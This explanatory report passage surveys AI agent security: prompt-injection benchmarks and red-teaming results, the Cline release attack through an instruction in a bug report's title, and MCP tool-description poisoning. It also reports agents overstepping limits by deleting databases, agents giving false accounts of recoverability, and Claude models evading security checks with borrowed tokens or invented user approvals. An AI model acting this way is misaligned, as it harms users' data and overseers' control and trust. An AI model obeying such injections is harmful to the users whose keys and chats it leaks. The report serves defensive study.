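The researchers' remedy, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. After this training, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and one hardened model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult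 tasks. *AutoPI* (2026) describes another tool built to find attacks that differ substantially from one another.

### The Gray Swan contest and benchmark

The most widely used outside test comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. It ran the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with help from AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Contestants competed for $40,000 in prizes and saw the 13 models only under random names, so a model's reputation could not influence which models they attacked. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code, or operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

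Success rates varied widely between models around the 3% average. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios, and against Claude in 13. General ability explained little of this variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on Kimi succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to how each developer trained its models.

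Some attacks worked on many models with only small changes. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL also worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses therefore has reason to develop attacks against the most resistant one.

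Gray Swan turns the best attacks from its contests into a benchmark for new models. The version in Anthropic's system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from contests in the first half of 2026. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models they are attacking, so Anthropic keeps the comparison fair by reporting results only for models that contestants had not attacked.

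Attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. The rates within 15 attempts were 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without probes. Most of Fable 5.1's failures came when the agent operated a computer through the screen, where attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use.

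These results are impressive, but they come from fixed attacks that people had developed against other models. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether old attacks still work, but it doesn't measure how well Fable 5.1 would resist attacks that the contestants spent three weeks developing against it.

PromptArmor's benchmark ranks the developers differently. It includes Claude Fable 5.2, an upgrade Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Attacks succeeded in 10.0% of test cases for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The margins of error are about four percentage points for the Claude models and Astra, so the gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra could be due to chance, but Gemini's lead over Fable 5.2 probably isn't. The two benchmarks use different attacks and tasks, so neither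 ranking shows how well the models resist injection in general.

Gray Swan held further contest rounds in the first half of 2026 and again in July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published for its own model. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week bug bounty that offers large prizes for injections that work on agents as companies deploy them. The bounty should give better evidence about finished products than tests of a model alone.

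### A stronger attacker and a fallback model

Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security, and its system card includes tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on newer ones. In the coding tests, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports results for an earlier version of Shade and for a stronger one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer on more varied attacks.

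The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. The browser test used attacks that testers had first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The protected version of this test combined probes with a second classifier that checks the agent's actions.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded without probes | Attempts that succeeded with protection | Scenarios broken despite protection |
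|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The high coding figures are partly due to another safeguard. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that look for dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When the hacking classifier is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the request instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Dividing the overall success rate of 56.87% by 64% suggests that almost nine in ten of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded.

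A safeguard against one danger therefore increased exposure to another. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The fallback made no clear difference on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks there succeeded 0.06% of the time when the fallback model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did.

The 2,826 failed attacks are good evidence that Fable 5.1 is more resistant than Opus 4.8, but not that it is immune. The classifier diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have included the most effective attacks. Shade had also practised on earlier models rather than on Fable 5.1. Users are exposed to whichever model answers, so the difference between the two is of little comfort to them.

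Opus 5 did worse in the same test. The stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts without probes and 18.21% with them, and in both cases it succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Some of the successful attacks were on Opus 5 itself rather than a fallback model.

For Fable 5.1, probes blocked just over three quarters of the attempts by either version of Shade that would otherwise have succeeded. But against the stronger version, they reduced the number of broken scenarios only from 38 to 36, because an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario can fail most of the time and still break it. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive and treats it as a stress test, since real attackers usually can't practise on the exact task, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Both points are fair, but anyone can pay to use Fable and practise against it, and GPT-Red's attack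 on the vending machine shows that practice on a good simulation can carry over to the real system.

### What a thousand attempts add up to

Even a success rate of 0.1% can be too high if an attacker can keep trying, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, in 1,000 attempts and over 99% in 5,000. Fable 5.1's measured rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was about 0.07% (five successes in 7,124 runs), which would give a chance of about 50% over 1,000 attempts. Five successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but any rate close to this one leads to a similar conclusion.

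Real attempts are not independent, though. If one wording in a thousand always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is still 0.1%. An attacker who sends 1,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of including one that works. Sending a single wording to 1,000 people instead gives the attacker a 0.1% chance of succeeding with all of them, and otherwise the attack fails with all of them.

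The contest results suggest that real attacks lie between these extremes. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. So once an attacker finds a wording that works, the chance that it works on the next attempt is closer to 50% than to 0.1%.

Some scenarios were also much harder to break than others, and some received fewer attempts. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of 324 per scenario. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each had had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke only 13.

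The odds also change over time, rising as attackers learn from failures and falling as defenders block senders, update probes and retrain models. The 63% is better treated as an illustration of why small percentages matter than as a forecast for any particular company.

### Whether injection can be solved

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have solved prompt injection, though their results might suggest that they soon will. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 6.5% against Fable 5 to 1.0% against Fable 5.1. OpenAI reports that on its hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI expects its training method to keep improving because it can use today's models to attack and train their successors. Criminals have so far made little use of the more advanced attacks,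 and further progress in defense could make injection unprofitable for most of them.

*AutoPI* describes a growing view that developers can contain the vulnerability but are unlikely ever to eliminate it. David C warns that there may never be a complete fix, because a model's input has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want an agent to follow some of them, such as the steps for installing a program. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

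A low attack success rate may mean that the model is secure, or that the testers didn't find the right attack. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can't prove that a defence is secure. They broke 12 defences, most of which had looked secure in earlier tests.

Much of the disagreement is about what "solved" means. The best models are close if it means that attacks copied from elsewhere seldom work, but not if it means that a skilled attacker who can practise will fail, as the 36 broken scenarios show. They are even further from offering a guarantee like the one parameterised queries give against SQL injection, and these results give no reason to think that more training will produce one.

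Whether an occasional failure is tolerable also depends on what the agent can do. It may be tolerable in an assistant that only summarises public web pages, but not in one that can send payments or read a company's files. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text from controlling their actions, in addition to training more resistant models.

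## Attackers who redirect an agent's tools: the Cline release and a WhatsApp demonstration

On February 17, 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI programming tool with some 5 million installations. For about eight hours, anyone who installed Cline's command-line version also got OpenClaw, an AI agent they had not asked for. The attacker needed Cline's publishing credentials and most likely obtained them by writing an instruction in the title of a bug report.

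### A bug report with an instruction in its title

Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue, a public message that reports a fault or requests a feature. On December 21, 2025, they added an AI agent to sort new issues and write first replies. The software around the agent copied each issue's title directly into the prompt. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes how a stranger could exploit this with a title that mentions an error, followed by an instruction to install a helper program before investigating. The model would receive this prompt injection along with Cline's own instructions, much as Copilot received the EchoLeak email.

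The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which followed the instruction every time Khan tried it on a copy of the project. Khan doesn't give the number of attempts. Opus 4.5 had been the most resistant model in Gray Swan's public contest, but this attack resembled ordinary work, because programmers often have to install something before they can investigate a fault.

The next step was tool misuse. Cline had allowed the agent to run commands, edit files and fetch web pages, although sorting issues takes little more than reading files and posting replies. The agent used its command tool to install the "helper" from the attacker's copy of the project. Such packages can include a script that runs automatically during installation, so the model had no chance to inspect the script before it ran. The attacker's code was now running on the agent's machine, and the rest of the attack didn't need the model.

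### From the sorting agent to the release

Access to that machine was of little use by itself because, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the machine was temporary and could not change Cline's code. A separate automated job, which released a test version of Cline every night, held the publishing credentials.

However, the two jobs shared a cache, where GitHub stores downloaded components so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. A job can't overwrite existing items in the cache, but once the contents exceed 10 GB, GitHub deletes the items that have gone unused the longest. Since November 2025 it has done this immediately rather than within a day. The attacker's code could therefore fill the cache with junk until the real components were deleted, then store altered ones under the same names. The nightly job would load these at about 2 a.m. UTC and run the attacker's code,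 which could copy the credentials.

Cline's credentials for publishing test versions gave the same access as those for its main product. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension tie credentials to the publisher, so one set covers everything that publisher releases. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, Cline released its test and ordinary versions under the same package name.

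This half of the attack was an ordinary software supply-chain attack, which reaches people through software they already trust. The techniques were well known, and Khan had published a tool that automates the cache attack. Attackers had previously reached such release systems mainly by contributing code or taking over a maintainer's account, but the AI agent made access easier because they only had to open an issue. Cline now describes its arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands.

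### Five weeks of unanswered warnings

Khan reported the flaw on January 1 by email and through GitHub's private reporting channel. Khan tried three more times over the next five weeks, once by messaging Cline's chief executive, but the only response to any of these attempts was a ticket number.

By then someone else was using the same technique. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened the issue on January 28, with an instruction in the title much like Khan's, and closed it about five minutes later. Bargury thinks the attacker found the method in Khan's public test copy of the project. Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly job failed in ways that Khan recognised as signs of a poisoned cache.

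Khan published the flaw on February 9. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all, but it had deleted the wrong npm credential, and the management page it used to check did not list the one that remained. On February 17, someone used the remaining credential to publish version 2.3.0. Cline required a maintainer to approve production releases, but the rule applied only to its own release process, which the attacker bypassed.

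*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected is unknown, because automated systems that build software also download packages. A monitoring service run by Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The release had come from a user account instead of Cline's automated system and lacked the usual signed record of where the package was built. Cline published a clean version almost eight hours after the bad one.

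The sources disagree about how serious this was. The only changes in version 2.3.0 were the version number and a line that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Cline calls the result benign and says nobody took any user data. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without the user's knowledge, because it runs permanently in the background, can read files and run commands, and remains after the user removes Cline. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw, but that flaw affected older versions and the script installed the latest one. The attacker could have used the same credential to publish a version that stole passwords, so the outcome was mild more because of the attacker's choice than because of Cline's safeguards.

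Bargury believes the attacker was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. The account that opened the issue had also probed a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. Bargury's theory is plausible, but nobody has identified the account's owner. The evidence connecting the January issue to the February release is also circumstantial. Bargury could not recover the script the attacker ran, and Cline's post-mortem explains how the theft could have happened but shows no records of it. The failed nightly jobs and the anonymous email are both consistent with that connection, though, and none of these sources offers another explanation for the stolen credential.

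### How Cline and its users could have broken the chain

Cline did not bring the sorting agent back, and says any future one will have read access but won't be able to run commands. Jobs that hold publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache. Releases on npm now rely on proof of identity that GitHub issues to a particular job, so there is no lasting credential to steal. Likhith reports that earlier releases had already used this method. If so, Cline had adopted the safer method but left an old publishing credential valid.

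Khan also recommends releasing test versions under a separate name with separate credentials, so that anyone who steals those credentials can't publish to users of the regular version. This would have limited the damage, but removing the agent's ability to run commands would have stopped the attack much earlier, however easily the model could be fooled. An injected title could still have made the agent post a silly reply.

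Cline's agent had no publishing rights, which is the usual advice for an agent that reads public text. A review of its permissions would have found only limited access to the project. The danger came from what its machine shared with another job, so a company that follows this advice also has to check what an attacker could reach from the agent's machine.

Users could have protected themselves by pinning Cline, which means telling the installer to keep a particular version until they choose to change it. StepSecurity sells a check that rejects any package version less than two days old, which would have been more than long enough in this case. Waiting helps only if someone examines the new version in the meantime, and it delays urgent security fixes.

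### Instructions in a tool's description

Malicious text can also come from the supplier of a tool, unlike in the Cline attack, where the tools were legitimate and the text came from outside. This can happen with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called a server offers tools to an agent and gives each one a name, a description and a list of inputs. The description is mainly for the model, which uses it to decide when and how to call the tool, although Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, calls it "human-readable". Like anything else in the prompt, a description can contain instructions that the model follows.

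The security company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning", though it doesn't involve training data. The company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrates it with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained an instruction to read the user's private keys and include them in an extra input. Cursor, a programming agent, followed the instruction. It asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the keys.

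A week later, in April 2025, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that a malicious tool could do harm without the agent calling it. The researchers connected Cursor to a legitimate MCP server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to their own server, which offered a random fact of the day. When the user approved the second server's tool, its description was one harmless sentence. The second time that server started, it supplied a new description instructing the agent to replace the recipient's number with the attacker's and add the user's recent chats whenever it sent a WhatsApp message. The next time the user asked the agent to message a friend, the agent sent the message to the attacker through the legitimate WhatsApp tool.

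A log of the agent's tool calls would show only calls to WhatsApp. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because its code did nothing harmful and the attack relied entirely on the server's description. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the attack either, because the agent was using the account of someone entitled to read the messages.

Cursor asked the user to confirm before sending the message, but the dialog showed only the recipient's phone number, which a user who relies on a contact list would be unlikely to recognise as wrong. The message looked like a short greeting because the stolen chats were far off to the right and the dialog hid the scrollbar. The current MCP specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before each call, but software can follow that advice and still mislead them, as this dialog did.

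In a second experiment, the researchers needed no malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing an injection. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message and leaked some of the user's contacts. This attack took more work than the first. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, partly because developers train them to rank sources. If so, this training protects against strangers' messages but helps anyone who controls a tool's description.

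Invariant Labs, which was selling protection against such attacks, reports no success rates, and current models resist injection much better than those of early 2025. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), lists the demonstration among "real-world" security issues, but the researchers attacked only their own setup. Microsoft says in a June 2026 post that attackers had used such techniques against company agents that year, but it names no victims. Its detailed example is a scenario in which a tool for checking suppliers' bank details gets a new description, after which a finance agent sends that tool a summary of 30 unpaid invoices.

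### Why one approval is not enough

Invariant Labs calls the switch to a malicious description a "rug pull". It works because the user approves a tool once, by name, while the server can send a different definition the next time the agent's software asks for one. The MCP specification allows a server's tools to change. It recommends that the server notify the agent's software when the list changes, but the notice doesn't go to the user, and a malicious server can choose not to send it. The published list of changes for the specification's July revision includes no requirement to ask the user for approval again (Model Context Protocol, 2026). SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes that revision as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

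The developers have mostly not addressed this problem. For *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight products that use MCP tools or scan them for problems. They found none that asks for new approval when a tool starts to accept more inputs, though they could not determine how two of the products behave. One scanner had compared only the tools' descriptions, which would have caught the WhatsApp attack but not an update that gives an existing tool new powers without changing its description.

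Honest developers publish such updates too. Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer, originally accepted a command and a time limit, but a later version also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. The update was harmless by the usual standard, because everything that worked before still worked. But the same command can do different things in different shells, so if a company had written rules about which commands were safe in one shell, those rules might not be safe in another.

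In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur and colleagues studied 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers and found 580 changes to tools' inputs that left all old calls valid. Of these, 412 let the tool accept something new, and at least 76 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. The most important changes were concentrated in a few servers, so the study shows that they happen but not how common they are across MCP.

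The obvious remedy is to pin the tool's definition as well as its version. The agent's software stores a fingerprint of what the user approved, and asks again if the definition no longer matches. The difficulty is that definitions change constantly. Ameur and colleagues counted how many new approvals different rules would have required across 565 updates:

| When the software asks again | New approvals | Catches a swapped description | Catches a new power |
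|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the description or inputs | 2,004 | Yes | Yes |
| Any change to the inputs | 1,197 | No | Yes |
| Inputs may allow something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 | No | Yes |
| Old calls stop working | 617 | No | Only if old calls also stop working |

The strictest rule would have sent people three or four requests per update on average, enough that they would probably stop reading them. SchemaCaps needs only a third as many, but partly because it ignores changes to descriptions, and the WhatsApp attack worked by changing a description. A company could use SchemaCaps for inputs and have a specialist review descriptions, which Microsoft recommends reviewing as carefully as changes to the agent's system prompt. But none of these rules can detect a server that keeps the same definition and starts doing something else with the data it receives.

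The public registry of MCP servers offers little help, because it keeps no record of successive versions of tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that, among servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier. About 4.2% had moved to a different internet host, and there was no mechanism for telling people who had already installed them. Most of these changes may be innocent, but a user could not have told an innocent one from an attack. The study recommends that the registry treat a change of host as a reason to ask for consent again.

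An attacker may not need a malicious server, since many legitimate ones are poorly protected. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested MCP servers on the open internet and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way of checking who is allowed to connect. Some of these servers may not need it because they offer only public information, but the study also found 687 tools that could run commands on the server's computer and had no access controls.

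### The right tool with the wrong value

The WhatsApp attack made the agent use the correct tool with the wrong phone number. An attacker can sometimes cause this kind of error without giving any instruction. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, call it parameter poisoning, a parameter being a value that an agent passes to a tool. For example, a user asks an agent to pay a supplier whose account number is in a protected record. The attacker can't change that record but can put their own account number in a text the agent will read, such as an email or the note on a transaction. The agent then sends the supplier's payment to the attacker. Fraudsters have long deceived human bookkeepers in the same way, with letters announcing a change of bank details.

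This is hard to detect because agents routinely take values from documents. An agent that pays an invoice, for example, has to read the amount from a document. The usual input checks don't help much, since the attacker's account number is in the correct format. Agents also choose wrong values by accident, which makes an attack harder to distinguish from an ordinary error.

Wang and colleagues built 144 test cases on top of AgentDojo, covering banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. Each case has a clean version and a version containing false information from an attacker. An attack counts as successful if the agent carries out a tool call that contains the attacker's value. With no defence, attacks succeeded in 93% of cases against Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and in 58% against GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers didn't test any leading model from late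 2026, so the results don't show how well the best current agents would resist these attacks.

Several defences against injection did little to protect Qwen. Attacks still succeeded in 72% of cases with prompt sandwiching and 69% with spotlighting, both of which only add text to the prompt. MELON looks for tool calls that the agent makes even without the user's request. It reduced the rate only to 79%, which is unsurprising because the user had asked for the payment and the agent would not have made it otherwise.

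Wang and colleagues' own defence, AuthorityFlow, first uses the user's request to work out which sources may determine which values in a tool call. For instance, a hotel review might be a good source on the quality of the breakfast, but not on where to send the deposit. When the agent is about to call a tool, AuthorityFlow traces each important value back to the text that supplied it, and blocks the call if that text wasn't allowed to determine the value or doesn't support it.

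AuthorityFlow reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen to 9%, while the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 90% to 83%. CaMeL, a stricter design that also tracks where data comes from, let only 0.7% of attacks succeed, but the agent then completed just 44% of ordinary tasks. When the researchers removed AuthorityFlow's check on whether a source has authority, 62.5% of attacks succeeded. Confirming that a value appears somewhere in the documents is therefore not enough, because the attacker will have put it there.

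Blocking a bad payment also doesn't get the right person paid. When attackers had planted false information, agents with AuthorityFlow completed only 27% of the users' original tasks. Adding a step that proposes a corrected value and checks it again raised this to 58%. A person would have to handle the rest.

AuthorityFlow relies on a language model's judgements, so an attacker could try to mislead that model too. With Llama 3.3 as the checker instead of Qwen, the attack success rate rose from 9% to 24%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the checker needs to become more robust, and an attacker who adapts to it might well succeed more often than their 144 fixed cases did. For payments, a simpler safeguard is to have the bank's or company's own software accept only account numbers from a list that the agent can't edit. The agent then couldn't send money to a false account number, even if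 an attacker had tricked it into trying.

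## Agents that deleted data with no attacker involved

AI agents can do serious damage without an attacker. Cyera, which sells security products, counts 188 cases of such harm in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. The count doesn't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. But the best-known cases show fairly clearly how these accidents happen.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

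Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to make an app for a database of business contacts. The app, the database and the agent were all on Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. After nine days, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, meaning to make no more changes. He came back to find that the agent had run destructive commands on the live database, wiping records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

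SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. Both rules were only text in the agent's prompt. The agent still had access to change the database, so the freeze depended entirely on the model following it.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint. Replit recovered the data. Such a false statement can be as harmful as the deletion, because a user who believes it may not try the backup.

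Many news stories quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", and Lemkin accused it of inventing reports and user data to cover up what it had done. The false reports matter, but the agent's explanation is of little use for working out what happened, and the log of commands is better evidence. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by producing likely tokens, and "I panicked" is a likely thing for a person to write after deleting a database.

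In a post quoted by Dhaka Stream, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists Replit's fixes as separate databases and safer rollback.

### A project cache and a whole drive

On November 27, 2025, a developer known publicly as Tassos M was working on an app with Antigravity, Google's programming tool. He needed to restart the app's server and asked the agent to clear the project's cache, a store of temporary files. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* records that the agent ran a Windows command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The agent ran it on the top level of the D: drive instead of the project's folder.

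Tassos was using Antigravity's Turbo mode, which let the agent run the command without checking with him, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. The agent could also reach the whole drive, although it needed access to only one folder to clear the cache.

When Tassos asked whether he had given permission for this, the agent replied that he had not. Fudzilla (2025) quotes it as blaming the command's "quiet" option for bypassing the Recycle Bin. That explanation was wrong, because the option only turns off the confirmation question and the command never uses the Recycle Bin.

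A file-recovery program failed to restore the user's images and videos, but Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025) reports that he had copies of most of the lost files on another drive. Google said it was aware of the report and investigating. Other users wrote on Reddit that Antigravity had deleted parts of their projects.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, it lost its production database to Cursor, the programming agent that Invariant Labs had used in its WhatsApp demonstration, this time running on Claude Opus 4.6. (Some reports date the loss to April 25, when the founder, Jer Crane, wrote about it.)

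The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem without asking, by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed deletions.

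The volume held the live database and its recent backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that Railway's interface let a single request delete both without confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself, and noted that Railway had been encouraging customers to use AI agents.

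PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive then helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* confirms that PocketOS eventually got it back. The deletion is not in doubt, but the agent's reasons for it are uncertain because, as The Verge warns, some of the details come from the agent's own account.

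### Misread requests, excess access and pressing on

In the Antigravity accident, the agent misread Tassos's request to clear a cache and got the location wrong. Newer models still make similar mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

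Misreading explains the other two accidents less well. Lemkin's instruction was clear, and the PocketOS agent had run into an obstacle that a careful employee would have reported, but both agents pressed on. Training can encourage this by rewarding a model for finishing a task, however it does so. Anthropic found that some of its training exercises for Claude Mythos 5.1 had accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and that the model then guessed them in other exercises too. The company removed the faulty exercises from later training.

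All three agents had more access than their tasks required, so a mistake could destroy more. If the Antigravity agent had been able to write only to the project folder, the same wrong command would have failed. Excess access is the easiest of these problems for a customer to fix, because the customer can't retrain the model.

### What Anthropic found in its own use

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show that AI developers have the same problem. The June 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. In it, Anthropic writes that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal.

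Researchers searched records of the company's own programming sessions for cases in which Claude models had deleted files, altered production databases or done similar damage without permission. They cut each record off just before the destructive action and had different models continue from there for up to eight actions, mostly with simulated tools. Mythos 5 took destructive actions about as often as the earlier Mythos Preview and more often than Opus 4.8. Its mistakes also tended to have wider effects, such as changing a shared database rather than code on one machine.

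Anthropic calls such behaviour rare and says it flags 1–2% of sessions. It doesn't make clear whether these are ordinary sessions or test sessions, which all started from a point where a model had already gone wrong. If they are ordinary sessions, a programmer who starts ten a day would see a flagged one every week or two, though many of these might be no worse than skipping an automatic check on new code.

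The same card has a much smaller figure from monitoring of internal use, where the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The two figures are closer than they look, because a completion is a single model output and a long session can contain hundreds. At 200 completions a session, a rate of 0.01% would affect about 2% of sessions.

Some of the examples resemble the public accidents. When a security check blocked a command, the model ran it under another name. In another case, it invented a message from the user approving a change to an experiment, then made the change. In an automated test, the model was blocked from using a tool "due to security concerns", so it found another employee's access token and used that. Its written reasoning had described this as "ethically questionable".

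Newer models have improved, but not steadily. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings from Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that on a test of destructive actions, Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 (the model in the PocketOS accident) 8.2%, and Mythos Preview 0.8%. Mythos 5 did no better than Mythos Preview in the June comparison. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 ignores explicit limits less often than earlier released models did. Monitoring still caught it working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, again in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

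Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own in these cases. It was trying to finish the user's task. Before the September card came out, the company had disclosed more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests, in which Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic considers these incidents worse than anything of the kind in its system cards. All these figures come from one developer, and they don't show that Claude is more reckless than its competitors.

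### Limiting the damage

The usual advice is to keep test and production systems apart so that an agent working on one can't change the other. This requires separating credentials as well as data. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent found a token that worked outside it. A token for the test system should not work in production, and production tokens should not be stored anywhere the agent can read.

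Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. PocketOS lost its recent backups along with its database because both were on the same volume. Tassos's copies survived because the command that deleted his files targeted a different drive. If the agent also had write access to the backup drive, a slightly different mistake would have deleted both. It is safer to keep a copy on a disconnected disk or in an account whose password or token the agent doesn't have. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covered a report that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's next season. If the report is right, a disconnected copy would have been an inexpensive way to protect against that loss.

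A service can also make deletion reversible by hiding the data at first and erasing it only after some days. Replit's rollback had a similar effect and was the main reason Lemkin's case ended well. The delay takes up storage, and some data, such as a customer's records after a privacy request, must actually be erased. The agent must also be unable to erase the hidden data early.

Software should require a person to confirm any deletion that can't be reversed. Telling the agent in its prompt to ask first helps. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers gave Mythos 5 impossible tasks, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist, and the model sometimes wrote the missing email and sent it. Instructions not to do this made it less common. But Lemkin's instructions failed, and a rule that an agent usually follows is not enough to protect a company's only database.

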